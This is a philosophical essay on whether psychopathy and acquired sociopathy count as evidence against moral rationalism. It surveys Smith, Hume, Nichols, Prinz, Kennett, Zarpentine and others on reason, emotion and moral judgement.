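# Sociopathy as evidence about whether ethics follows from rationality

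## What psychopathy is, and which claims about reason it is meant to test

Moral rationalism is a family of views on which moral requirements are requirements of reason, or reasoning well leads a person to moral concern. Immanuel Kant is its most famous defender, and Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) shaped much of the recent discussion. The rival view, sentimentalism, holds that moral judgement and motivation rest on emotions such as sympathy and guilt. Psychopaths appear to be a counterexample to rationalism because they seem to think clearly and pursue their aims with some skill without caring about right and wrong. If they are rational, reasoning well is not enough to make a person moral. How much this would undermine rationalism depends on what "psychopath" and "rational" mean, and on which of several rationalist claims the example contradicts.

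### Psychopathy and the conditions near it

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines antisocial conduct with emotional deficits. People with the disorder tend to threaten, deceive or break the law repeatedly, and they show shallow emotion, little empathy and no guilt. They usually have no delusions, compulsions or obvious intellectual impairment. Wonderly points out in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that few are like the sadists in popular films, and cites an estimate that psychopaths make up less than one per cent of the population and are overwhelmingly male.

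"Sociopathy" is an informal near-synonym for psychopathy and not a current diagnosis. The word had a more official use in the 1960s, when Lee Robins applied it to maladjusted children who grew into antisocial adults. American psychiatrists built the diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder on her work. The American Psychiatric Association's manual includes that diagnosis and left it unchanged in the fifth edition, according to eCampusOntario's *Psychopathy*. The diagnosis rests mostly on conduct: aggression, theft and rule-breaking in childhood, followed by deceit, recklessness and repeated law-breaking in adult life. Lack of remorse is among the criteria, but shallow emotion and superficial charm are not. A person can therefore have antisocial personality disorder without the emotional profile that interests philosophers.

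Acquired sociopathy, by contrast, is the loss of previously normal social and moral conduct after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The famous case is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation*, such patients typically score high on tests of moral reasoning but have low skin-conductance responses (a measure of emotional arousal) to moral stimuli. Most of them learned right and wrong normally before the injury. A psychopath's troubles begin in childhood, so it is unclear whether he ever did.

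### Cleckley's patients and Hare's checklist

Sackris's *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* begins the history of psychopathy with the physician Benjamin Rush, who wrote in 1786 about a man named Servin, a prodigy in science and art with no comprehension of laws or moral norms. The modern picture of the psychopath comes from Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941. Cleckley worked at a state hospital in Georgia, where about an eighth of his patients fitted no existing diagnosis, according to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”*. These patients conversed pleasantly and passed mental evaluations, but their records showed that they could not lead normal lives.

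Cleckley thought that these patients were blind to value because they lacked emotion. "It is as though he were colorblind, despite his sharp intelligence," he wrote of one of them. Goodness, evil, love and horror did not move the man, and he could not see that they moved anyone else. A colour-blind person can learn to say that grass is green without seeing the colour as other people do. Cleckley believed that his patient could likewise repeat the words for values and say that he understood them, but had no way of finding out that he did not.

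Philosophers probably took to this passage because it describes a good mind with one thing missing. Cleckley's sixteen diagnostic criteria fit that description less well. Some, as the online textbook Noba notes, concern apparent psychological stability, including charm, intelligence and freedom from nervousness. Others concern poor judgement and a failure to learn from experience, which we would not expect in someone who reasons well.

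Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, based his Psychopathy Checklist on Cleckley's criteria. Its revised version, the PCL-R, is the instrument that researchers use most. A trained clinician interviews the person, studies the case files and gives each of 20 items a score of 0, 1 or 2. Jurjako and Malatesti (2016), in *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy*, list them all. Eight concern manner and feeling: glib charm, a grandiose sense of one's own worth, pathological lying, manipulativeness, lack of remorse, shallow affect, callousness, and refusal to accept responsibility for what one has done. The remaining twelve concern the person's way of life and record:

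- a need for stimulation, poor control of behaviour, impulsivity, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals;
- living off others, promiscuity and many short marriages;
- early behavioural problems, juvenile delinquency, revoked conditional release and a variety of crimes.

Researchers commonly divide the total score similarly, into one factor for emotional detachment and another for antisocial behaviour (University of Wisconsin, *Psychopathy Checklist-Revised*).

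The maximum score is 40. According to Wonderly, the average person scores about 4. Clinicians in North America usually diagnose psychopathy at 30 or above, while those in Europe often use a cutoff of 25. An offender who scores 27 may therefore count as a psychopath in a European study and as a comparison subject in an American one.

Fifteen items at full marks add up to 30, so someone can reach the North American threshold while scoring 0 on lack of remorse, shallow affect and callousness. A diagnosis therefore does not guarantee that a person lacks guilt or empathy, and researchers disagree about whether everyone above the threshold shares a single deficit. The checklist also gives points for impulsivity and for having no realistic long-term goals, so high scorers will include many imprudent people regardless of how imprudence is related to lacking a conscience.

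### What "rational" can mean

*Moral unreason* (Maibom, 2005) takes a principle of instrumental rationality from Kant: whoever wills an end also wills the means that are necessary to it and in his power. The principle does not restrict which ends a person chooses, so a burglar who wants the jewels and intends to learn when the owners are away satisfies it as well as a surgeon does. It applies to what a person intends, whether or not he succeeds. Jurjako and Malatesti give the example of someone who shoots at his friend's attacker and hits the friend by accident. He still satisfies the principle, because he intended a suitable means to his end.

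A substantively rational person also responds correctly to reasons, including reasons for having some ends and giving up others. The philosopher Matthew Talbert, whom Wonderly quotes, describes a psychopath who counts the pleasure of owning your possession as a reason to take it, and who judges that the effect on you gives him no reason not to. He may plan the theft without error, but if the harm to you really is a reason against it, he has missed that reason and his thinking is flawed by the substantive standard.

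A further requirement, that a person's desires cohere with his judgments about what he has reason to do, fits neither description exactly. Suppose a man concludes, after reflection, that he has good reason to stop drinking, but this conclusion has no effect on what he wants. He may have made no mistake about means, and an observer can see that something is wrong without knowing whether his conclusion is true. Smith calls such a person irrational by his own lights. Philosophers often class this kind of coherence with the means-end principle as "structural" rationality, and contrast both with responsiveness to reasons.

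The choice between these senses partly determines, before any testing, whether psychopaths count as rational. If being rational includes responding to moral reasons, and psychopaths do not respond to them, then psychopaths are irrational by definition and nobody needs to test them. But this makes rationalism much less interesting, because an amoral person who reasons flawlessly by every other measure would have no cause to worry about failing this one. If being rational means only taking the means to one's ends, psychopaths may well be rational, but it is then hard to see why anyone expected rationality to produce moral concern.

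### Three forms of the claim

In its most direct form, rationalism is the thesis that moral requirements are requirements of reason. Smith divides this into two claims, which the philosopher Chris Zarpentine distinguishes before arguing against one of them. The conceptual claim is that our concept of a moral requirement is the concept of a reason for action. The substantive claim is that there are requirements of reason corresponding to our moral requirements. Someone who accepts the conceptual claim but rejects the substantive one would hold that to call an act "wrong" is to claim that everyone has a reason not to do it, and that ordinary moral claims are false because no such reasons exist. J. L. Mackie defended a position of this kind. Smith regards the conceptual claim as established and the substantive claim as open, though he is optimistic about it.

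A different claim, motivational internalism, ties moral judgement to motivation. In its plain form, it holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, not to do it. Depression is a problem for this claim, because a severely depressed woman may still believe that she ought to visit her sick brother but feel no inclination to go. Smith and others therefore added a condition. Under Smith's practicality requirement, someone who judges it right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Eggers, in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, discusses a family of such versions, in which the condition may be rationality, psychological normality or virtue. Externalists deny that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected.

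Smith derives the practicality requirement from the conceptual claim. On his analysis, judging that it is right for me to help means judging that I have a reason to help, which means judging that I would want to help if I were fully rational. If I judge this but have no desire to help, I am incoherent, because my desires don't match what I believe I would want if I were fully rational. A man who concludes that he should stop drinking but has no desire to stop is incoherent in the same way.

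The third form is the convergence claim, which holds that all or most sufficiently rational minds would arrive at the same ethics. Smith needs something like it, because on his account moral reasons exist only if fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. Following Bernard Williams, he counts people as fully rational only if they have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones and deliberate correctly. He adds that correct deliberation includes trying to fit one's desires into a systematically justified whole, which can mean dropping some and acquiring others. No living person meets that standard, so some philosophers reply that no actual person could refute a claim about fully rational people. Smith concedes that nothing guarantees convergence, but he finds it reasonable to expect and points to the agreement people have reached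 about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights.

Shaun Nichols, a sentimentalist, has an argument against convergence that does not depend on psychopaths. He imagines rational Martians whose emotions, and therefore norms, differ from ours. According to an essay published by IEET, we might be appalled by the Martians, but we could not truthfully accuse them of an intellectual mistake. Psychopaths serve as evidence that the scenario is realistic, since they appear to be human beings with different emotions and different moral judgements. This inference depends on their thinking being otherwise unimpaired.

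These claims call for different counterexamples. To refute the practicality requirement, a critic has to find a rational person who judges an act wrong but has no motivation against it, so someone who never makes the judgement is not a counterexample. The convergence claim is more vulnerable, because a fully rational person without moral concern would count against it whether or not he sincerely judged anything wrong. The reply that psychopaths do not grasp morality therefore defends the link between judgement and motivation, but not convergence. The weaker version of convergence, about most rational minds, can tolerate a few exceptions.

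### Five statements that cannot all be true

Much of the literature on psychopaths and moral judgement amounts to a choice among the following statements, each of which has had serious defenders.

1. To judge an act wrong is to judge that there is reason not to do it.
2. A rational person is moved by such judgements.
3. Psychopaths make moral judgements.
4. Psychopaths are rational.
5. Psychopaths are not moved at all by their moral judgements.

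Suppose a psychopath judges it wrong to rob a neighbour, as statement 3 allows. In doing so, he judges that there is reason not to do it (statement 1). He is rational (statement 4), and a rational person is moved by such judgements (statement 2). He must therefore be at least slightly motivated not to rob the neighbour, which contradicts statement 5. Giving up any one of the five statements removes the contradiction. The first two are philosophical theses about judgement and reason, but the other three are about actual people, so a question in ethics has come to depend partly on prison research.

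The contradiction arises only if "rational" means the same thing in statements 2 and 4. A psychopath who is good at choosing means to his ends is rational in one sense, but statement 2 concerns coherence between what a person thinks he has reason to do and what he wants. Someone could have that skill without this coherence, so evidence of the skill does not establish statement 4 in the sense used in statement 2.

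Externalists reject statement 1 or statement 2. Philippa Foot asked why an indifferent man could not treat the moral "should" as giving him no reason to act, which is how most people treat the "should" of etiquette. Such a man can agree that robbery is wrong but deny that this gives him any reason to refrain, so he is a counterexample to statement 1. David Brink's "rational amoralist" understands what morality demands and does not care, and Bromwich (2013) notes that philosophers often cite psychopaths and depressives as real examples of amoralists. Zarpentine argues that psychopaths make moral judgements, that their defect is emotional, and that some may be fully rational. He concludes that Smith's substantive claim is false and that this also casts doubt on the conceptual claim, statement 1.

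Roskies (2003) uses acquired sociopathy to argue for externalism. On her account, the brain-damaged patients have normal moral beliefs and make moral judgements but are not inclined to act on them. They are better candidates than psychopaths for people who understand morality but are unmoved by it, since they presumably understood it before the injury. An internalist like Smith can answer that the injury also made them practically irrational. Against this, Roskies argues that internalism is either substantive and false or too weak to be philosophically interesting.

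Many internalists give up statement 3 instead. Smith, like the philosopher R. M. Hare (not Robert Hare of the checklist) before him, says that amoral people use moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense. When such a person calls robbery wrong, he means that other people call it wrong, much as an atheist may say that a certain day is holy. *Psychopathy and internalism* (2020) offers a middle position, on which psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, finds an ambiguity that has confused this part of the debate. Calling psychopaths insensitive to moral reasons may mean that they are unaware of those reasons, which counts against statement 3, or that they are aware of them but unmoved, as statement 5 requires.

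Rationalists who reject statement 3 still face an objection. Jesse Prinz, a sentimentalist, also denies that psychopaths make genuine moral judgements, but uses the point against rationalism. He argues that if people with intact reasoning and blunted emotions cannot even form such judgements, then emotion is necessary for forming them. His argument challenges the idea that reason supplies the judgement, but not the link between judgement and motivation.

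That is one motive for giving up statement 4, as Maibom does. She argues that psychopaths have impaired practical reason, so rationalists can explain their moral deficits just as well as sentimentalists can. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also finds rationalism compatible with the evidence. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, allows that the deficit may be emotional but argues that responding to the norms of reason involves emotion, so a person with blunted emotions is to that extent a worse reasoner. *On Rational Amoralists* contends that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. The conceptual objection has some force against rationalists who count psychopaths as irrational merely because morality doesn't move them, since whether that is a failure of reason is the point in dispute.

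Statement 5 gets the least attention, and it may be the easiest of the five to doubt. Internalism requires only that a person be moved to some extent, and Eggers argues that even its unconditional form makes a much weaker claim than its critics have supposed. A robber wanted the money more than he wanted to do right, but he may still have felt some reluctance, and even a long criminal record doesn't rule that out. To support statement 5, a critic would have to measure a motive that never determines what the person does, and an internalist would have the same difficulty proving that the motive exists.

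## The case that psychopaths refute moral rationalism

Philosophers who cite psychopaths as evidence against rationalism usually insist that psychopaths are rational, and they blame the moral failure on emotion. Coates describes the simplest version of the argument before answering it. On this version, psychopaths behave as badly as they do because of emotional deficits, not rational ones. If moral norms were norms of reason, people who reason soundly would respond to them. Psychopaths do not, so moral norms are not norms of reason. The underlying idea comes from David Hume, who wrote long before there was research on psychopathy.

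### Hume and the sensible knave

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought we use reason to trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to discover facts, including what causes what. A merchant can calculate what he owes a supplier, but he will not be moved to pay unless he wants to be honest, keep the supplier's goodwill, or stay out of court. Hume allowed that we may loosely call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve it. Beyond that, he saw no grounds in reason for criticising what someone wants. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

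Hume argued that moral convictions influence what people do and reason alone does not, so moral convictions cannot come from reason alone. He traced them to feeling, especially sympathy. If he was right, a person could reason perfectly well and not care about right and wrong, because reasoning alone would not make them care.

Hume described someone rather like this in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but thinks a wise man takes advantage of the exceptions. He cheats a business partner when he can do so safely and without weakening the trust on which everyone depends. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an argument to satisfy such a man. He replied that honest people have a peace of mind that the knave gives up, and that knaves often overreach and get caught. Neither reply shows that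 the knave has made a mistake in reasoning, unless he values that peace of mind or has misjudged the risk.

Zavaliy (2008), in *The Phenomenon of Amoralism*, places the knave in a long line of such figures, including Callicles and Thrasymachus in Plato's dialogues and Thomas Hobbes's "Foole." A rationalist can reply that these characters reason well only because the writers who invented them say so. Zarpentine says his argument could have used the knave, or the "successful criminal" imagined by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. He prefers psychopaths because real people make the problem more pressing, and because psychopaths draw attention to emotion's role in moral life. But the knave is prudent by definition, and many people who score high on the psychopathy checklist are not, so it would take evidence to show that any psychopath reasons as well as the knave.

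### Nichols on the concept of a moral judgement

Shaun Nichols gave the best-known version of the argument in "How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism" (2002) and developed it in his book *Sentimental Rules* (2004). He argues separately against two theses, either of which could be true without the other. Conceptual rationalism, which he finds in Smith, is a claim about what moral judgements mean. Empirical rationalism is the psychological claim that people in fact reach their moral judgements through their rational faculties.

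In his review of Nichols's *Sentimental Rules*, Sinclair reconstructs the book's attack on conceptual rationalism. Nichols holds that conceptual rationalists are committed to motivational internalism, which they usually defend by denying that apparent amoralists really make moral judgements. He replies that this denial, if correct, would be a conceptual truth, and on Smith's method conceptual truths are platitudes that anyone who has mastered the concept accepts. He therefore asked undergraduates about a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but does not care. Most thought the criminal really did understand that it was wrong. Nichols concluded that amoralists are possible and that internalism is false.

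This is the weaker half of his case. In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues tried to replicate the survey, but they got quite different results and found several problems with its design. People were more willing to say that an unmotivated person understands that an act is wrong than that he believes it, and a majority seemed to have some internalist conception of moral belief. But in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund found surprisingly little support among laypeople for the best-known versions of internalism. Even if the public clearly agreed, Smith would not have to accept their view because, as Sinclair points out, he allows philosophers to revise a platitude that conflicts with others. Smith's practicality requirement also makes an exception for irrational people, which is why Reichlin, in *The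 Neosentimentalist Argument Against Moral Rationalism*, thinks the survey does not threaten the kind of internalism that rationalists hold.

### The search for a rational defect

Nichols's attack on empirical rationalism depends much more on what psychopaths are like. He starts from what he calls core moral judgement, the judgement that it is wrong to do things that make others suffer, such as hitting them. People who make this judgement treat hitting as especially serious. They think it is wrong in other countries as well as their own, whatever the authorities say, and they explain that it hurts the victim. In a study of English prisoners by the psychologist James Blair, psychopaths did not distinguish such acts from breaches of convention. If moral judgement comes from our rational faculties, a rationalist should be able to say which of those faculties psychopaths lack.

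An obvious candidate is perspective-taking, the ability to imagine a situation from someone else's point of view. Rationalists have good reason to favour it. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel based concern for others on recognising that one is only one person among many, all equally real. Someone who could not imagine another person's point of view might never recognise this, and his callousness would then come from limited understanding.

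Nichols rejects the suggestion by comparing psychopaths with two groups of children. Three-year-olds make core moral judgements long before they can simulate other people's thinking. Autistic children make them too, even when they have great difficulty working out what others think. Core moral judgement therefore cannot require skill at perspective-taking. Psychopaths also do not obviously lack this skill, since a successful liar has to keep track of what his victim believes.

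The comparison with small children also counts against many other defects of reasoning that a rationalist might blame. A three-year-old is worse than almost any adult psychopath at logic, planning and arithmetic, but knows that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. The rationalist has to find a defect that psychopaths have and three-year-olds do not.

Nichols thinks the sight of someone suffering upsets the children in a way that it does not upset psychopaths. He points to evidence that psychopaths do not respond normally to the suffering of others, and Zarpentine cites older experiments in which they showed little bodily arousal at another person's distress. Moral judgement must involve more than this emotional response, because the suffering of earthquake victims also upsets us, yet we do not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Nichols therefore adds a "normative theory", a learned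 body of rules against harming people. On this account, a psychopath has learned the rules but treats them like any others because he lacks the emotional response.

If feeling sets the rules against harm apart, other strong feelings should have a similar effect on other rules. Nichols tested this with disgust. People who were disgusted by a breach of manners, such as a dinner guest spitting into his glass before drinking from it, were more likely to treat the rule against it like a moral rule. This result strengthens his case because it comes from ordinary people and does not depend on anyone's diagnosis.

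The comparison with autism is less secure. In 2008 Zavaliy drew nearly the opposite lesson from it, arguing that the contrast between amoral and autistic people shows that amoralism comes mainly from a fundamental mistake in judgements about good and evil, not from emotional deficiency. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the word "empathy", which covers both working out what another person feels and being upset by it. An autistic child may find it hard to work out what someone feels but still be upset by it, and Nichols's explanation requires only that the child be upset.

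Sinclair accepts much of the psychology but doubts that it refutes rationalism. Even if people need certain emotions to make moral judgements, those judgements may still be exercises of reason. Similarly, a reader needs eyesight to follow a printed proof but uses reasoning to check that it is valid. Reichlin adds that an account of how three-year-olds acquire morality need not hold for adults, who often make moral judgements without feeling anything at the time. Breaking a promise may disgust us less than spitting in a glass, yet we regard it as much more serious. Reichlin infers that reflection has helped shape the rules themselves. He concludes that Nichols has an effective argument against extreme rationalists, who give emotion no part in morality, but not against moderate ones.

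### Prinz's sentimentalism

Jesse Prinz gives emotion a larger role than Nichols does. Nichols thinks emotion explains why we treat certain rules as special, but he doesn't think it is part of what a moral judgement means. Prinz holds that judging stealing to be wrong is having a sentiment against it, a standing disposition to feel anger at others who steal and guilt if one steals oneself. On his view, a person who had never had such feelings could learn which acts other people call wrong, but could not judge them wrong himself.

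Prinz uses psychopaths as evidence that moral judgement requires emotion. He traces their condition to a shortage of basic negative emotions, especially fear and sadness. Punishment frightens most children and another child's tears sadden them, and guilt and remorse develop out of these reactions. A child who hardly has these reactions learns moral words without acquiring moral sentiments. Prinz thinks psychopaths behave badly because they cannot make genuine moral judgements.

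This explanation removes one reason to prefer rationalism. Prinz can explain why moral judgements normally move people without Smith's appeal to coherence, since emotions move people and, on his view, a moral judgement is an emotional attitude. He and Smith agree that psychopaths only mimic moral judgement, so the case is not evidence for one view over the other until someone shows why the mimicry occurs. Prinz cannot show this with his own definition, because if judging an act wrong simply is having a certain sentiment, people without the sentiment fail to judge by definition. He needs independent signs that something is wrong with psychopaths' judgements, which is why Blair's study matters to him as much as to Nichols.

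### A dilemma about irrationality

In *On Rational Amoralists*, Andrei Zavaliy argues against rationalists who insist that amoral people must be irrational somehow. He considers two readings of this accusation and argues that it fails on both. It may mean that amoral people choose poor means to their ends, but research on the intelligence of some of them contradicts this. It may instead mean that they have the wrong ultimate ends and values, but then the rationalist has to appeal to external reasons, which are reasons a person has regardless of what he wants or values.

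Zavaliy thinks that every account of external reasons rests on controversial assumptions, is biased towards objectivism, and alienates people from the reasons it assigns to them. Suppose a judge tells a murderer that he had a conclusive reason to spare his victim, although nothing the murderer cared about counted in favour of sparing her. The murderer may well ask in what sense this reason was his. Zavaliy bases part of his argument on Ted Bundy, the American serial killer, who gave a rather sophisticated justification of his crimes.

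His answer to the accusation of poor means-end reasoning needs better evidence than this. An intelligent person may still fail to intend the means that his ends require, and a clever defence of a crime is weak evidence of how the criminal reasoned when he committed it. A Kantian will agree that external reasons are controversial and still believe in them. Smith's position is also hard to fit into the dilemma, because he does not accuse the amoralist of choosing poor means, and he connects a person's reasons with what that person would want after deliberating correctly. To answer him, a critic has to argue about what people would want after such deliberation.

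### Zarpentine against Smith

Smith's substantive claim depends on fully rational people converging on the same desires, and Zarpentine challenges that convergence. He argues that psychopaths' moral judgements diverge from ours, as Blair's study suggests, and that the divergence comes from weak emotional responses rather than any defect of reason. Some psychopaths may therefore be fully rational and still not share our desires, in which case the substantive claim is false.

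Zarpentine then turns to the conceptual claim. If we keep it after giving up the substantive one, we are left with Mackie's conclusion that there are no moral requirements. Zarpentine is unwilling to accept this. He finds it at least as plausible that there are genuine moral requirements, and that many human beings are capable of moral agency, as that the premises from which Smith derives the conceptual claim are true. If we have to choose, he would give up rationalism to save morality. Anyone who wanted to keep the practicality requirement would then need a separate argument for it.

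Smith could reply that a psychopath's desires would not survive an attempt to fit them into a systematically justified whole. Zarpentine answers that Smith would have to show this without assuming that moral desires are the right ones. Smith defines what is desirable as what fully rational people would want, so it would be circular for him to define fully rational people as those who already know what is desirable. This objection establishes only that a psychopath's desires might be systematically justified, and Zarpentine does not describe a psychopath whose desires are.

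Another reply comes from Smith's discussion of Harman's successful criminal, whom Smith accuses of intellectual arrogance. The criminal keeps to his opinion about what there is reason to do even though almost everyone disagrees, and he can't say why his opinion should count for more than theirs. According to Zarpentine, this accusation is fair only if convergence is likely, and Smith admits that nothing guarantees it. Agreement might also have causes other than good reasoning, as when everyone who looks at an optical illusion makes the same mistake. Zarpentine quotes the philosopher Richard Rorty, who attributed the moral progress of the last two centuries to "sad and sentimental stories" rather than a deeper understanding of rationality. If Rorty is right, the agreement about slavery that encourages Smith is evidence of changed feelings. This defence of the criminal works better for a sceptic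 who has considered whether rational people would agree than for a psychopath who has never asked himself the question.

### What has to be true of psychopaths

Montello writes in *Rational Requirements for Moral Motivation* that psychopaths "appear rationally intact but are emotionally broken". All these arguments depend on something like this being true, and it combines several empirical claims.

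- Psychopaths reason normally in whatever respects rationalists expect to produce moral concern. Skill in choosing means would be enough against someone who derives morality from that skill alone. Against Smith, a psychopath's desires must also fit together and match his own judgements about what he has reason to do.
- Psychopaths have an emotional deficit, and it causes their moral failings. If the two merely occur in the same people, some third factor, such as a problem with attention, might explain both.
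- Psychopaths make moral judgements of the kind that the particular argument requires, and here the arguments pull apart. Nichols's psychological argument needs them to judge harmful acts abnormally, and Prinz needs them to make no genuine moral judgements at all. A critic of the practicality requirement needs them to judge sincerely and feel no motivation, so evidence that helps this critic would hurt Prinz.
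- People with the diagnosis are sufficiently alike for results about groups to apply to individuals. Otherwise an average taken over a prison sample might combine clear-headed men who feel little with impulsive men who feel a good deal.

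## The case that psychopaths are less rational than they look

Many rationalists accept psychopaths as a fair test of their view but deny that psychopaths are rational. For this reply to work, they have to find a defect of reason that explains why psychopaths do not care about other people. Showing that psychopaths manage their own lives badly is not enough, because a critic can admit that they reason badly and still blame their callousness on a lack of feeling.

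### Kennett on ends and the reasons they give

Jeanette Kennett, who has defended rationalism in several papers on psychopathy, thinks rationalists need to claim only that certain rational capacities are essential to moral agency and that moral judgements are judgements about reasons. If so, a person who is bad at recognising reasons in general will be bad at morality too. According to Wonderly, Kennett holds that the psychopath is at best rational in the short term, because he has no coherent conception of his ends that extends over time.

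Having an end involves more than wanting something. A woman whose end is to become a surgeon has reason to find out what training she needs, to study on evenings when she would rather go out, and to drop the plan if she discovers that her hands shake. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, describes a prisoner whose stated plans included careers in cooking, surgery, flying and architecture, though he had no qualifications for any of them. Levy thinks these ideas were more like fantasies than goals, since a person with a goal sees himself as working towards it. The prisoner apparently did not see that any of his stated ends gave him reason to act.

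Kennett adds that psychopaths often choose "grossly disproportionate means to their immediate ends". Robert Hare describes one who stopped for beer on his way to a party and realised he had forgotten his wallet. He did not want to walk back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. Kennett and her co-author Steve Matthews call this "not just immoral" but "stupid".

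It was stupid because he presumably wanted both to have beer and to stay out of prison, and he could have done both by fetching his wallet. If he really cared about nothing beyond that evening, he violated no principle about means and ends. Kennett argues that rational agency takes more than choosing means. A rational agent can also ask whether a desire gives him a reason to act, and can act on the answer by planning and exercising self-control. She thinks psychopaths are severely limited in both abilities. But Wonderly notes that some philosophers would not call this irrationality. A man who never questions his desires may just not be using one of his rational capacities.

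Kennett connects this defect with morality by citing research on child development. Children begin to reflect on their desires and control themselves at about the age when they begin to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. She and Matthews conclude that the same capacities make us responsive to moral claims, and that rational amoral agents probably do not exist. The shared timing is weak evidence of a common cause, because small children acquire many abilities at about the same age. The three-year-olds in Nichols's argument are also poor at planning and waiting, yet they know that hitting is wrong.

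A bigger difficulty is that psychopaths show no general failure of decision-making as severe as their moral failure. Even the philosopher Antony Duff, who thinks their practical understanding is seriously defective, describes them as adept at short-term reasoning about how to satisfy their desires. Levy accepts that some high-functioning psychopaths seem to pursue plans successfully over time. Wonderly asks why the moral deficits are so much more severe than the rational ones if both have the same source. Kennett's account also seems to predict that people who cannot plan will be callous, yet plenty of people who drift between jobs and spend their wages in a day are kind. Maibom relies partly on learning experiments, which might reveal a subtler impairment, but Jurjako and Malatesti dispute what they show.

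*Are Psychopaths Responsible?* distinguishes being receptive to reasons, or recognising that something counts for or against an act, from being reactive to them, or being able to regulate one's behaviour accordingly. Impulsiveness is mostly a failure to react to reasons. The man who robbed the petrol station may have known that it was a bad idea and done it anyway. But a psychopath who hurts someone seems not to recognise the victim's pain as a reason to stop, and poor self-control would not explain that.

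### The contrast with autism

In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), Kennett had already suggested a more specific defect. Psychopaths are often said to be amoral because they lack empathy. Kennett objects that autistic people also lack empathy but are not amoral, so a lack of empathy cannot make someone amoral. She has in mind autistic people without severe intellectual or language impairments, many of whom care a great deal about rules and about whether other people follow them. Drawing on Kant, she thinks these people have a "reverence for reason", a concern to act as reason requires, and that psychopaths lack it.

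Nichols also cites the case of autistic people, but he uses it to show that moral judgement does not require skill at perspective-taking. Kennett draws the stronger conclusion that moral agency does not depend on empathy.

Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, examines two of Kennett's examples, both of autistic people. Temple Grandin built up a mental library of scenes of how people behave, which she replays to predict what someone will do. Jim Sinclair once met a person who was sobbing with grief and could not answer questions. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that some response would be better than none, but did not know what to do. Eventually Sinclair realised that the person needed to be touched. Kennett thinks Sinclair treated the distress as a reason to act and was trying to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be.

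Bollard's main objection concerns the ambiguity in "empathy" that also affects Nichols's use of autism. Kennett treats affective empathy, the emotional response to what someone feels, as a product of cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what they feel. She therefore assumes that people who are poor at working out what others feel will not respond emotionally. Bollard cites experiments that suggest otherwise. In one, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but those who did notice responded emotionally and comforted the parent as often as the other children. In another, autistic participants had trouble judging the feelings of people in photographs, but once the experimenters told them what those people felt, their emotional reactions were as strong as everyone else's.

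Psychopaths seem to have the opposite profile, reading other people well but responding to them weakly. If so, the two groups do not share the deficit that Kennett's argument requires. Affective empathy could explain why autistic people are moral and psychopaths are not, as sentimentalists have claimed.

Bollard also doubts that Jim Sinclair's behaviour shows reverence for reason. Sinclair may have wanted to do whatever was right, to do what people normally do when someone cries, or simply to comfort the person. Only the first would count as acting from duty in Kant's sense, and we cannot tell from the story which motive he had. The story does show that someone can work out by deliberate reasoning what other people grasp at once. This is evidence that moral agency doesn't require quick social intuition, but moral agency may still require concern for others.

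A Humean could go further and say that reverence for reason is itself a feeling or a desire. This would not greatly trouble Kennett, who points out that Kant thought people need moral feeling to be receptive to reason. She suggests that psychopaths may lack the ordinary displeasure people feel when their own attitudes conflict. But if the lack of such a feeling is the psychopath's basic defect, Kennett and the sentimentalist now agree that he has an emotional deficit and disagree about whether it is also a defect of reason.

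### Whether it is arbitrary to count only one's own pain

Some philosophers also argue that psychopaths make a particular mistake. Suppose a man takes a pill for his toothache but thinks that his neighbour's equally bad toothache gives him no reason to do anything. Presumably his own pain is worth stopping because of how it feels. His neighbour's pain feels the same, so the man seems to be treating like cases differently only because one of them is his.

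Thomas Nagel developed this idea in *The Possibility of Altruism*, starting with prudence. Tomorrow's toothache gives me a reason to see the dentist today, even though it doesn't hurt yet. If I denied this, I would be treating the present as special, when it is only one time among others. Nagel thought that someone who ignores other people's pain makes a similar error about persons, and he compared it to solipsism, the belief that no mind but one's own exists.

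The philosopher David Pearce made a simpler argument for a similar claim in a 2013 debate on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as davidpearce. He imagines Jane, who wants to keep drinking with her friends although she will have a stronger preference tomorrow not to have a hangover. She also wants a burger, although the cow has a much stronger preference not to have its throat cut. In both cases, her own present desire is more vivid to her. Pearce argues that this only reflects a limit on what she can easily perceive, and that a perfectly rational agent would satisfy the stronger preference each time. Anyone who does otherwise, in his view, is falling for an "egocentric illusion", which he thinks natural selection gave us because it helped our ancestors reproduce.

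The argument is weakest at the step from "this pain is bad for her" to "I have a reason to stop it". An egoist can accept the first statement without inconsistency. He says that everyone has reason to relieve their own pain, and he applies this rule to his neighbour and himself alike. A chess player knows that her opponent has as much reason to want to win as she has, but this doesn't give her a reason to let him win. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who would have liked to refute egoism, conceded in *The Methods of Ethics* that an egoist who claims only that his happiness is good for him cannot be argued out of his position in this way.

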